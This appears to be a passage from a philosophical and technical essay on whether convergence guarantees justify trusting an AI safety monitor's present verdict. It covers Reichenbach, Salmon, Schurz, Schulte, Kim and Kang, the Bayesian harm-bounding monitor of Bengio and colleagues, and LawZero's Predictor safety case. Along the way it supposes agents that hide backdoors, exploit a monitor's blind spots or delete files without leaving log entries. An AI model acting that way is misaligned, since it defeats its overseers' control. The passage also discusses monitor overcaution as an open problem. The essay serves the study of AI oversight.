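- So induction is never worse than its alternatives, and it may be better.

Even if every step were right, the argument would justify using the rule but not believing its current estimate. It would give an operator a reason to choose a monitor that converges over one that may never converge. Briesen concedes that after any number of observations, the observed frequency may be as far from the limit as it can be. He regards this as a sign that science is open-ended rather than a fault in the method. That is a fair defence of continued inquiry, but it doesn't help someone who has to rely on an answer today.

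He also points out that Reichenbach left out an option. If no limit exists, a person who suspends judgment avoids false beliefs, and so does better than one who follows the straight rule. Briesen replies that people often cannot avoid making predictions. That reply is weaker for an operator who can hold back an action and ask a colleague.

Another objection is that infinitely many rules converge if the straight rule does. On day 30 of the running example, the monitor has missed 30 of 3,000 harmful actions, so the straight rule estimates a miss rate of 1%. A rival rule adds $1470/n$ to the observed frequency, where $n$ is the number of harmful actions so far, and caps the result at 100%, which gives an estimate of 50% on day 30. After three million harmful actions, which would take the agent about eighty-two years, the two rules differ by only 0.05 percentage points, and their limits are the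 same. Replacing 1,470 with another number between −30 and 2,970 can produce any estimate from 0% to 100% on day 30. This is finite alteration again, except that the rival rules approach the straight rule gradually.

Briesen replies that the straight rule is simpler and that the other rules converge only because they approach it. Reichenbach thought it was also less risky. But the operator wants to know whether the miss rate is near 1% or near 50%, so she needs a reason to think the simpler rule is closer to the truth after 3,000 cases.

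### Salmon's attempt to single out one rule

Salmon (1963), in *On Vindicating Induction*, tried to eliminate the rivals by adding requirements that any sensible rule should meet. The normalizing conditions require that estimates for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes are never negative and add up to 100%. A rule that adds $1470/n$ percentage points to the frequencies of both misses and catches fails, because its estimates on day 30 are 50% for misses and 148% for catches.

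Salmon's other requirement, linguistic invariance, is that an estimate must not depend on the language in which one describes the data. Rudolf Carnap had studied rules that mix the observed frequency with an even split between the outcomes. Take the rule

$$\frac{m + 3000/k}{n + 3000},$$

where $m$ is the number of misses and $k$ the number of outcomes that the language distinguishes. If it distinguishes misses and catches, the estimated miss rate on day 30 is 25.5%. If it has separate words for catches by a fast filter and catches by a slower one, the estimate drops to 17.2%, although nothing has changed but the vocabulary. The straight rule's estimate is 1% in both languages.

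Hacking (1965) found it remarkable that convergence and linguistic invariance should be enough to justify the straight rule, so he recorded some difficulties in *Salmon's Vindication*. The running example shows a separate gap. Suppose a rule always gives misses a starting weight of 10% and catches 90%, however many kinds of catch the language distinguishes. With the same 3,000 as before, its estimate is $(30 + 300)/6000$, or 5.5%. This rule converges, its estimates add up to 100%, and a change of vocabulary doesn't affect them. Excluding it requires a further demand that rules treat all outcomes alike, which someone who expects few misses has no reason to accept.

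Another problem for the straight rule is that its predictions depend on how outcomes are described. Call an outcome a "swatch" if it is a catch up to day 30 or a miss after that. Swatches make up 99% of the outcomes so far, so the straight rule predicts 99% swatches in the long run, which means a miss rate of 99%. Nelson Goodman raised this problem with "grue", a colour word that applies to green things examined before a certain time and to blue things otherwise. Salmon's defence of the straight rule depends on restricting which predicates are allowed. That restriction is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about which features of the past will continue.

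Even a proof that only the straight rule is acceptable would not show that its early estimates are accurate. After a single harmful action, the straight rule's estimate of the miss rate is either 0% or 100%.

### Judging methods by their records

Briesen thinks the most damaging objection to Reichenbach concerns a soothsayer. Even in a world without limiting frequencies, someone with perfect foresight could predict each event correctly, so it is false that no method succeeds there. Reichenbach answered that the soothsayer's successes would then have a limiting frequency of their own, which the straight rule could find. But he did not explain how this would justify induction about ordinary events, and Briesen discusses two possible explanations.

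One is Gerhard Schurz's "meta-induction", which bases its predictions on the predictions and past success of all accessible methods. Simply copying whichever method was right last time can fail badly. If two monitors always contradict each other and take turns being right, each is right half the time, but someone who copies the last winner is always wrong. Schurz instead takes a weighted average. If $p(M)$ is monitor $M$'s probability that the next action is harmful, and $s(M)$ is its success rate (one minus its average error so far), the combined forecast is

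$$\frac{\sum_M w(M)\,p(M)}{\sum_M w(M)}, \qquad w(M) = \max\bigl(0,\; s(M) - s(\text{combined})\bigr).$$

Suppose that after 500 labelled actions the combined forecast has a success rate of 0.90, and three monitors have rates of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.85. Their weights are 0.06, 0.02 and 0. If the best monitor puts the probability of harm at 90% and the next best at 10%, the combined forecast is 70%.

Unlike Reichenbach's argument, this method comes with a finite bound. With $k$ monitors and $n$ labelled cases, its success rate is at most $\sqrt{k/n}$ below that of the best monitor in the pool. For three monitors and 30,000 cases, the gap is at most one percentage point. The bound holds in every world and does not assume that the cases are i.i.d.

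The bound has serious limits for safety, though. It compares the combination with the best available monitor, which may be poor. It also requires someone to find out after each action whether that action was harmful. Since a monitor that clears everything is already right 99.99% of the time, a gap of one percentage point is far too wide. With three monitors, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 points only after 300 million labelled actions, or three hundred days of the agent's work.

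The bound also barely constrains today's forecast. After 30,000 cases, replacing one forecast with its opposite changes the average by at most 1/30,000. So finite alteration still works on any single day, although altering all of the first 10,000 forecasts could now change the average substantially. This is close to Peirce's problem of knowing something about a long series but having to act on a single case. Briesen writes that only Schurz's weighting is optimal in the short run, but exponential weights, another standard scheme, also have a finite bound, and the two schemes can produce different forecasts for the same action.

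Briesen proposes applying the straight rule to the methods themselves. He calls a method reliable if the long-run share of its correct predictions exceeds some threshold, say 80%. If a reliable method exists, the straight rule will eventually identify it from its record, and if none exists, no procedure can find one. The soothsayer is no longer a counterexample, because a reliable soothsayer has a limiting success rate by definition. Briesen also expects scientific methods to have better records than clairvoyants in the actual world.

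An operator could sensibly judge her monitors in this way. But Briesen concedes that two of Reichenbach's problems carry over, the dependence on the long run and the existence of rival rules. If a monitor has given the right answer in 99% of cases, the straight rule puts its long-run accuracy at 99%, while a rival rule that is equally certain to converge puts it at 50%. Whether the operator should believe the monitor's verdict therefore depends on whether she should believe a given estimate of its accuracy.

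### Convergence as a minimum standard

Kelly's *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* observes that Reichenbach's vindication has almost no following among philosophers today but inspired formal learning theory, which combines his standard of long-run success with logic and the theory of computation. In this tradition, convergence is a minimum standard. It rules out a monitor that always answers "this agent will delete the backups some day", because that answer never becomes correct if the agent never deletes them. Monitors that do converge can be held to further standards.

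Schulte (2001, *Means-Ends Epistemology*) recounts Salmon's conclusion that Reichenbach's approach constrains what to believe in the short run only with separate norms of inductive rationality, such as Bayesian ones. Schulte thinks Salmon gave up too soon. He keeps the idea of choosing methods as means to an end and adds two ends, which are to reach the truth quickly and to change one's mind as seldom as possible. A method falls short on speed if another method converges at least as early in every possible world and earlier in at least one. He compares methods on the second end by the largest number of changes of mind each may have to make.

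In his example, a physicist looks for a particle with ever more powerful experiments, on the assumption that one of them will detect it if it exists. If she answers "it does not exist" until an experiment detects it, she will change her mind at most once. If she starts with "it exists" and keeps detecting nothing, she has to switch at some point, or she will never reach the right answer if the particle does not exist. A later experiment may then detect it, and she will have to change her mind a second time. Withholding her answer for a while adds no changes, but she will take longer to reach the right answer if the particle does not exist. Only denying the particle until it is detected meets both standards.

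The question about deleted backups has the same structure, so the added standards favour the monitor that starts with the answer "never" over the one that starts with "some day". Convergence alone does not favour either monitor.

They also deal with Goodman's problem better than linguistic invariance does. Suppose a monitor either stays accurate forever or is accurate until some day and broken afterwards. Someone who expects accuracy to continue until the first breakdown changes her mind at most once. Someone who instead predicts on day 30 that the monitor will break on day 60 may have to change her mind when day 60 passes without trouble, and again when the monitor breaks on day 90. Renaming the outcomes makes no difference, because Schulte defines each hypothesis by the sequences of observations on which it is correct.

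But this is a reason to adopt the verdict "never", not to believe it. A monitor that starts with "never" changes its verdict at most once, and this would hold even if nine in ten agents of this kind deleted their backups within a year. If the agent deletes them on day 31, the monitor makes its one permitted change and still meets both standards. An operator who cares more about lost backups than about changes of verdict may prefer to start with the opposite verdict.

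Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, ranks kinds of convergence and holds that the best methods must achieve a higher kind wherever it is achievable. Lin explains why uniform convergence, the counterpart of a uniform guarantee, often cannot be achieved. For example, no method can achieve it on the question of whether all ravens are black, even if every non-black raven is certain to be observed eventually, because the first one may appear after a sample of any fixed size.

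If a white raven may stay hidden forever, convergence in every world is also impossible, because the observations are the same whether or not the raven exists. Similarly, an agent whose backdoor is never triggered can leave exactly the same log as an agent without a backdoor. A monitor that reads only the log cannot be right about both, so premise 1 holds only if the operator excludes one of them from the worlds she allows.

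Bayesian updating does not remove the difficulty either. Suppose the operator starts with a probability of 45% that there is no backdoor, 5% that there is one whose trigger never occurs, and 50% that there is one whose trigger will occur at some time. As days pass without an incident, the 50% shrinks towards zero, but the ratio of 45 to 5 never changes because the first two cases are indistinguishable. The probability of no backdoor therefore rises towards a limit of 90%. If she had started with 25% for each of those two cases, the limit would be 50%. Lin looks for a kind of convergence that is weak enough to achieve and strong enough to constrain both present conclusions and a Bayesian's starting probabilities. With such a constraint, the operator might learn which starting probabilities are reasonable, but she would still not know how often agents have hidden backdoors.

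### What a bridging premise has to supply

The operator needs to replace premise 2. The most direct replacement is a bridging premise that the monitor has settled by today with probability at least $1-\delta$. The present verdict is then true with at least that probability. But this follows without premise 1, so the argument no longer uses the limit guarantee.

A proof of convergence can help justify belief in a present verdict if the premise connecting the two is conditional on the monitor settling. Suppose the operator has reason to believe that if the monitor ever settles, there is a 95% chance that it has done so by day 30. If she gives it only a 70% chance of ever settling, the probability that it has settled by day 30 is 66.5%. A proof of convergence raises this to 95%, because it removes her doubt about whether the monitor will settle. She still needs other grounds for her estimate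 of when it will settle.

A known rate of convergence is one possible source of justification. To use a bound like the one for twenty warning signs, the operator needs evidence that its assumptions hold. If she gets that evidence from another method that is accurate only in the limit, a regress begins. For instance, if she estimates the number of tools the agent can use by counting those in the log, she has to ask whether the count has settled. She can avoid this by fixing the number herself with a sandbox that accepts only forty commands and whose code she can inspect. It is much harder to ensure by design that future actions will resemble past ones.

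Another source of justification is a probability distribution over settling times. If $T$ is the settling time, the verdict on day $t$ is correct with probability at least $P(T \le t)$. If the operator is certain that the guarantee covers the actual world, this bound approaches 1 as $t$ grows, so she can expect the verdict to be probably true eventually. Suppose an unsettled monitor has the same chance of settling each day. If that chance is 10%, the probability that it has settled by day 30 is 95.8%. If it is 0.01%, the probability is 0.3%. Both distributions are compatible with the limit guarantee. The 95.8% is also an average over all verdicts, so if fewer than 4% of verdicts are alarms, every alarm could be wrong.

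Evidence about settling times is hard to get because the operator cannot observe when a monitor has reached its final verdict. Suppose fifty earlier monitors have not changed their verdicts for a year. Some verdicts may still change, and to judge how likely this is, the operator needs the distribution of settling times, which is what she wanted to estimate from these monitors. She can avoid this circularity by building test agents, some with backdoors and some without, so that she knows the right verdict for each. But then she can count how many verdicts on day 30 were right, without estimating settling times at all.

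That count is a track record and no longer refers to settling. If the monitor was right about 970 of 1,000 test agents on day 30, statistical methods can estimate its accuracy on other agents drawn from the same population. To apply that estimate to her own agent, the operator also needs a reason to think that it resembles the test agents. She could look up how well earlier track records carried over to new agents, but that would be another track record, and she would need the same kind of reason to rely on it. The regress stops when she accepts some resemblance between old and new cases without further proof, or when she creates it by drawing the cases at random from the population she cares about.

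This is Hume's problem, and it affects all learning from experience, but limit guarantees have a further problem. If the operator can assume that all cases are i.i.d., a track record of 1,000 cases supports a definite conclusion about the monitor's present accuracy. A limit guarantee still gives no date by which the monitor will be accurate, because a universally consistent rule can converge arbitrarily slowly on i.i.d. data. The gap in premise 2 would therefore remain even if Hume's problem had a solution. If two monitors have the same track record on day 30 and only one has a limit guarantee, the guarantee gives the operator no more reason to believe that monitor's verdict today.

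### Must a monitor prove its own convergence?

In the preprint *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, Kim and Kang (2026) also argue that convergence is not enough. On their definition, a machine learns a true probability if and only if its estimates converge to that probability (the Truth Condition) and it derives this convergence itself, using only axioms, definitions and the data it has recorded (the Assurance Condition). They regard a machine that converges without such a derivation as a lucky guesser. The derivation cannot use a general assumption about the data, such as that they are i.i.d., because no finite record implies it. The machine must give its own convergence a probability of exactly 1.

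A monitor that met both conditions would give the operator a better argument for premise 1, since the proof would no longer depend on assumptions about the world that may be false, but it would not help her with premise 2. Kim and Kang write that the Assurance Condition concerns the limit, and that a machine may admit to errors early on. Finite alteration applies here too, because a machine that can derive that a monitor converges needs only one more step to derive that the same monitor converges with its first thirty days of verdicts reversed.

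Kim and Kang direct their charge of circularity at probably approximately correct learning, the source of many finite-sample bounds an operator might use. They consider the case where the thing to be learned is itself a probability, such as the true chance of rain each day. Counting a forecaster's errors would require knowing whether each forecast equals the true chance, and seeing whether it rains does not reveal this. The i.i.d. assumption removes the difficulty by treating the true chance as the same at every stage. Kim and Kang object that this is already a claim about the thing to be learned. They add that a bound derived from it holds whatever the record contains, so the data contribute nothing to it.

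However, the argument would be circular only if its premises already contained its conclusion, and assuming that a probability stays the same leaves its value open. With 30 misses in 3,000 i.i.d. harmful actions, Hoeffding's inequality gave a miss rate of at most 3.5%. Had the monitor missed 300, the same inequality and assumption would put the rate between 7.5% and 12.5%. The conclusion about this monitor therefore depends on its record, although the inequality holds for any record.

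The charge also has a limited scope. Kim and Kang prove circularity for targets that are themselves probabilities. When a monitor classifies actions instead, an investigator can often find out whether a particular action was harmful and count the wrong verdicts. The operator can also sometimes make the i.i.d. assumption true by the way she samples. If she draws actions from a fixed log with a random number generator, putting each one back before the next draw, her sample is i.i.d. however erratic the agent was, and a bound from that sample applies to the log. The objection still holds for future actions, because no finite record implies that they will follow the same distribution, which is Hume's point again.

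Kim and Kang's own example of successful learning involves no such inference about the future. They imagine an ideal corpus that contains every sentence people have used up to a certain date. The probability of a sentence is its share of the corpus, and a machine learns it by counting. They leave sentences outside the corpus as an open problem. The operator's equivalent of the corpus is a log in which investigators have correctly labelled every action up to day 30. By counting, she can find the monitor's exact miss rate on the 3,000 harmful actions in the log, with no assumption about how they arose, but the log does not contain the action that the monitor has to judge on day 31.

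## A Bayesian monitor with a limit guarantee and one with a bound at every step

For one family of monitors, theorists have proved both a limit guarantee and a bound that holds from the first observation. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a monitor that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The monitor judges actions as they come up because nobody can test an AI system in every possible situation beforehand.

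### Theories and their weights

The monitor has a list of theories about the world. Each theory assigns probabilities to everything the monitor might observe and to harm from every action the agent might propose. The list may be infinite, as long as one can number its members. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$. After the observations $z_1, \dots, z_t$, its posterior probability is proportional to

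$$P(\tau)\,P_\tau(z_1,\dots,z_t),$$

so a theory gains weight if it gave the observations a higher probability than its rivals did. Bengio and colleagues assume that one theory on the list is true, and the true probability of harm is the one this theory gives.

They compare the list to a committee of experts, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. The majority may outvote that expert. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but it would block almost every action, because a long list nearly always includes a theory that predicts disaster. The monitor therefore has to look for a pessimistic theory among those that the data still support.

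Suppose the agent wants to run a clean-up script that might delete a company's backups. The monitor has five theories, each with a prior of 20%. The operator blocks any action with an estimated harm probability above 5%.

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.50% |
| C | 10% | 4% | 0.40% |
| D | 4% | 10% | 0.40% |
| E | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |

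An ordinary Bayesian forecast averages the harm probabilities, weighted by the posteriors. The average is the sum of the last column, 1.76%, so a monitor that used it would clear the script. But if theory E is true, the script has a 40% chance of destroying the backups.

### An estimate that is eventually high enough

One rule in the paper picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the estimate. In the table, that is theory B, so the estimate is 2% and the monitor clears the script.

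Proposition 3.3 covers this rule when the observations are i.i.d., the theories all differ and the true theory has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, with probability one, there is a number $N$ such that the estimate is at least the true probability of harm from the $N$th observation on.

The proof relies on posterior consistency, meaning that the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate. Joseph Doob showed in 1949 that this happens with probability one if the true theory is drawn at random from the prior. When the theories form a numbered list, the result covers every theory with a positive prior, because the exceptions together have probability zero. The true theory therefore eventually has the largest posterior and keeps it. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm. For example, if E is true and its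 posterior has risen to 60%, its product is 24% (60% × 40%), and a theory with a smaller posterior needs a harm probability above 40% to match it.

This guarantee holds only in the limit, so, as with any such guarantee, altering the monitor's outputs at finitely many steps would not break it. The proof gives no value for $N$, which depends on which theory is true and on which data happen to be observed.

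How long the true theory $\tau^*$ needs to overtake a rival depends on how much their predictions differ. With each i.i.d. observation, the logarithm of the ratio between their posteriors changes by a random amount. The average change is the relative entropy of the two theories,

$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\ln\frac{P_{\tau^*}(z)}{P_\tau(z)}.$$

Suppose the true theory gives a certain warning a 2% chance of appearing in each log entry, and a rival that starts with a thousand times more weight gives it 1%. The natural log of the true theory's weight relative to the rival's rises by about 0.0039 per entry on average, so the true theory needs about 1,800 entries to catch up. If the true theory instead gives the warning a 1.01% chance, it needs about 13.7 million entries, even though the two theories may disagree completely about the clean-up script. Bengio and colleagues mention that further assumptions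 about the prior and the theories would yield rates of convergence, but they do not derive any.

### Keeping the true theory in play

The monitor's data are rarely i.i.d. because its verdicts affect what the agent does next. Bengio and colleagues also analyze the non-i.i.d. case, in which each theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations.

The true theory may then never dominate. Suppose it and a single rival each have a prior of 50%. The true theory gives the first observation a probability of 5%, the rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to 4.8% and stays there, because later evidence favors neither theory.

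But a large drop is unlikely, and the proof of this is short. Let $W_t$ be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory after $t$ observations. When the monitor observes $z$, Bayes' rule gives

$$W_{t+1} = W_t\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)},$$

where $p^*(z)$ is the probability of $z$ on the true theory and $m(z)$ is the average of its probabilities on all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. Since $z$ occurs with probability $p^*(z)$, the expected value of the fraction is the sum of $m(z)$ over all observations that can occur, which is at most 1. So the expected value of $W_{t+1}$ is at most $W_t$. A process with this property is a supermartingale.

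For example, suppose the true theory and its only rival each have a posterior of 50%, so $W_t$ is 2. An error message has a probability of 50% on the true theory and 90% on the rival, or 70% on average. If the message appears, $W$ rises to 2.8 and the true theory's posterior falls to 36%. If it does not appear, $W$ falls to 1.2 and the posterior rises to 83%. Both outcomes are equally likely on the true theory, so the expected value of $W$ is still 2.

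Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a supermartingale that is never negative has a probability of at most $1/k$ of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If nobody can expect to profit by holding a share, the chance that its price ever doubles is at most one half. Otherwise, one could buy it, wait for it to double and make money on average. Proposition 4.2 follows from applying Ville's inequality to $W_t$ with $k = 1/\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior.

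Two bounds on harm follow from this. The bound in Proposition 4.3 is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. In the table, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a prior of 20%, the divisor is 0.01, so the bound on the script's harm probability is 50%.

Proposition 4.5 usually gives a tighter bound. Theories are ranked by posterior, and a theory is kept if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the kept theories. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is kept at every step (Proposition 4.4), so the estimate is never below the true harm probability.

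In the table, theory C's 10% is a 10.5% share of the running total of 95%. The shares of D and E are 4.0% and 1%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the monitor keeps A, B and C, estimates the harm at 4% and clears the script. With $\alpha = 0.03$, it also keeps D, raises its estimate to 10% and blocks the script. The guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.01, at which the monitor also keeps E and its estimate rises to 40%.

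Unlike a limit guarantee, this one constrains the verdict on day 30. If someone changed the monitor's alarms in the first thirty days to "safe", the altered monitor could clear actions whose true harm probability is above the threshold, and the proof would no longer apply. Changing "safe" verdicts to alarms would not break the guarantee, because a monitor that blocks every action satisfies it. The theorem therefore supports the monitor's "safe" verdicts but not its alarms.

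A "safe" verdict also means only that the probability of harm is below the threshold. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the bound allows an average of a hundred harmful actions per million cleared, as many as the agent in the running example performs without a monitor. To limit the average to one a day, the operator would need a threshold of one in a million.

### An unknown prior in place of an unknown time

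To choose $\alpha$, the operator needs to know the true theory's prior, or at least a lower bound on it, but she doesn't know which theory is true. This problem is easiest to solve when the list of theories is finite and they all have the same prior. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, each of the 1,024 theories has a prior of 1/1,024. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.00005. The bound in Proposition 4.3 then multiplies the largest product by 20,480, so it falls below 100% only if every theory's product is less than one in 20,480. To show that an action's harm probability is below 1%, every product has to be less than about one in two million.

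The priors on an infinite list of theories have to add up to 1, so for any positive number the operator picks, some priors are smaller. For each theory with a positive prior there is an $\alpha$ small enough to protect it, but no single $\alpha$ protects them all. A limit guarantee is similar in that every world has a settling time, but there may be no single time that works for all worlds, as a uniform guarantee requires. The operator no longer has to deal with an unknown settling time, but still doesn't know the prior weight of the true theory.

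Suppose a theory's prior halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. A theory of 100 bits then has a prior of about $10^{-30}$, so with $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below $4 \times 10^{-32}$. If the operator chooses $\alpha$ assuming that the true theory takes 100 bits, but it takes 120, its prior is about a million times smaller than she thought. The guarantee then doesn't cover her case, and she may not be able to tell this from the data.

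The exchange still has advantages. The operator fixes the prior before the monitor runs, and she can inspect it. She does not have to wait for data or assume that they are i.i.d. If she can defend the claim that the true theory has a prior of at least one in a thousand, the theorem gives her a bound on the probability that today's action causes harm. That claim is a bridging premise that does not concern convergence.

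The main drawback of a small $\alpha$ is false alarms. Suppose a false theory gives every observation the same probability as the true theory does, but assigns a 90% probability of harm to a harmless script. The ratio of their posteriors never changes, so no amount of data removes the false theory unless its prior was already much smaller than the true theory's. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

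The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, which give heads a probability of $p$ and $1-p$. If $p$ is 60%, the posterior of the 60% theory is 98.3% when there have been ten more heads than tails, and the 40% theory has the same posterior when there have been ten more tails than heads. Both leads occur infinitely often, so the monitor repeatedly assigns almost all the probability to one false theory and then to the other. A complete theory of a company's computers, employees and AI agent would be far harder to write down than a theory of a coin. Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, since complete ones will generally be too large to compute with.

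Inaccurate records can also mislead the monitor. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the log records it. While the log is accurate, both give the same probabilities, so the data cannot distinguish them. If the agent finds a way to delete files without leaving an entry, the log fits the theory about records better, and the theory about harm, which is the true one, loses weight. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to make $\alpha$ small enough that the monitor very probably keeps both theories until the records first fail. If the true theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the monitor can then block the first attempt.

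### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated "bandit" game, named after slot machines, with ten actions called "arms". Each arm has ten features that the agent can see, each either present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and random noise raises or lowers each actual reward. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible hidden lists, and each corresponds to a theory.

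If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the game ends. The limit is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the agent's pursuit of high rewards conflicts with its safety. Otherwise a game lasts up to 25 steps, or until the monitor rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each of several monitors and rejection thresholds:

| Monitor | Deaths and reward |
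|---|---|
| Uses the true theory ("cheating") | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Averages over the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones; generally less reward than the cheating monitor |
| Proposition 4.5, $\alpha$ near 0 | Rejects almost every arm; few deaths and little reward, even at higher thresholds |
| Proposition 4.5, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
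| Proposition 4.5, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm; frequent deaths and, up to a point, more reward |
| Proposition 3.3 | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low $\alpha$ |

Even the cheating monitor does badly at a threshold of 10% because risks accumulate. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying. To limit the risk of a whole run, an operator therefore has to consider the number of actions when setting the threshold for each one.

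The rule from Proposition 3.3 was cautious in this game, but this does not confirm the theorem. The proof does not apply here because the data are not i.i.d. and two hidden lists can amount to the same theory.

The results for Proposition 4.5 are more troubling for the operator. The proof covers only values of $\alpha$ close to zero, and at those values the monitor rejected nearly everything. The proof does not cover the settings at which the monitor was useful. The test conditions were also unusually favourable. The true theory was certain to be on the list, all the priors were known, and a computer could calculate the posterior over 1,024 theories exactly. The simulation also drew each hidden list from the prior that the monitors used, which helps the monitor that averages because its forecasts are then right on average. An operator rarely has a prior that matches the world so well.

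In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues let an agent choose arms at random, with no rejections or deaths, and counted how often the estimate from Proposition 4.5 exceeded the true harm probability. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least $1 - 1024\alpha$, which is negative, and so guarantees nothing, once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. For larger values, the estimate was too high much more often than the theory required. But for arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall frequency came from the less dangerous arms, just as a monitor can have a tiny error pooled across all actions while missing every harmful one.

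### When the posterior takes time to compute

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a realistic list of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate it, but this brings back the problem of convergence, because the network may still be far from the posterior. They ask how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit the network's errors.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026 version) develops the theory of such a network, which it calls the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the paper as a formal safety case for "Scientist AI", the non-profit's plan for a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The training target is the posterior $P_n$ given $n$ fixed data records. The paper sets requirements for preparing these records but gives no complete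 algorithm, and it reports no experiments with a trained Predictor.

Here the monitor decides whether to release a prediction. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm in two cases, one where the system releases the prediction and one where it withholds it. The monitor compares the two estimates in log-odds, where a probability $p$ has log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$. For example, an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds by about 0.69. If the log-odds of harm are higher with release than without it by at least a set trigger, the monitor withholds the prediction.

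The paper calls a Predictor $Q$ dangerous if its use behind this monitor, over the whole period of deployment, raises the log-odds of harm by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that withholds everything. If $a_H(Q)$ is this rise and $Q_t$ is the Predictor at training step $t$, the result in the paper's Appendix A is

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} a_H(Q_t) = a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}.$$

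This guarantee holds only in the limit of increasing computation. The paper requires a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, but it assumes without proof that training approaches this minimum. The assumption covers only typical queries, so the Predictor may remain confidently wrong on rare ones, which an agent trying to get past the monitor has reason to seek out.

The paper also has to assume that the exact posterior would keep the total rise below $A_{\text{safe}}$. The limit on single predictions does not guarantee this. Suppose the trigger is 0.02 and the system releases a thousand predictions, each raising the log-odds of harm by 0.01. If these rises add up, they total 10, which takes the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 96%. The paper acknowledges that individually acceptable predictions could add up this way, and that the developer has to check or assume that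 they do not.

### From the limit to every training step

A Predictor might pass through dangerous states while converging to the posterior, and a developer has to stop training at some point. Theorem 5.26 is meant to cover every step. It concerns the probability, over the random choices in training, that a run has produced a dangerous Predictor by step $t$.

The argument groups Predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. Requirement 5.23 states that training never multiplies the dangerous share of a band by more than a constant $C_{\text{bad}}$. In every band the share at step $t$ is then at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, and averaging over the bands gives

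$$\Pr(Q_t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. This bound holds for each step separately, unlike the bound from Ville's inequality, which covers all times at once. If a developer looks through 100,000 versions and picks one, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous could, under the theorem, be as high as one in 10,000.

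The theorem follows from Requirement 5.23 in a few lines of algebra, so the strength of its guarantee depends on the size of the two constants. Under the requirement, $C_{\text{bad}}$ only has to be finite, which is easy to satisfy with finitely many bands because a share can never exceed 100%. If the dangerous share of a single band starts at one in a trillion, a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of a trillion always meets the requirement, but the bound is then 100%.

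The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of a hundred users, with a hundred critical turns in each conversation. The monitor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, likewise argues that Predictors with goals of their own are an exponentially small fraction of possible Predictors.

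The paper offers the independence calculation only as an illustration, and independence is unlikely in a neural network, which uses the same internal features to answer many questions. Suppose a single error, such as treating steady flattery as harmless, causes all 10,000 misjudgments, and one Predictor in a hundred makes it. The dangerous share is then 1%. The theorem still holds in this case, since $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual share, but nobody has shown that the share is small for any particular kind of harm.

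The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that the training signal never depends on what happens when people use the Predictor's answers. Training rewards agreement with the posterior, so it does not directly select for Predictors that cause harm. It can still favour them by accident if dangerous Predictors share some feature that affects training, such as unusually large or small gradients (the quantities that determine how training changes the network).

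Appendix B of the paper splits the bound for each band into four parts:

$$\exp\left(K + K^{\mu} + \ln N_H - d\Psi\right).$$

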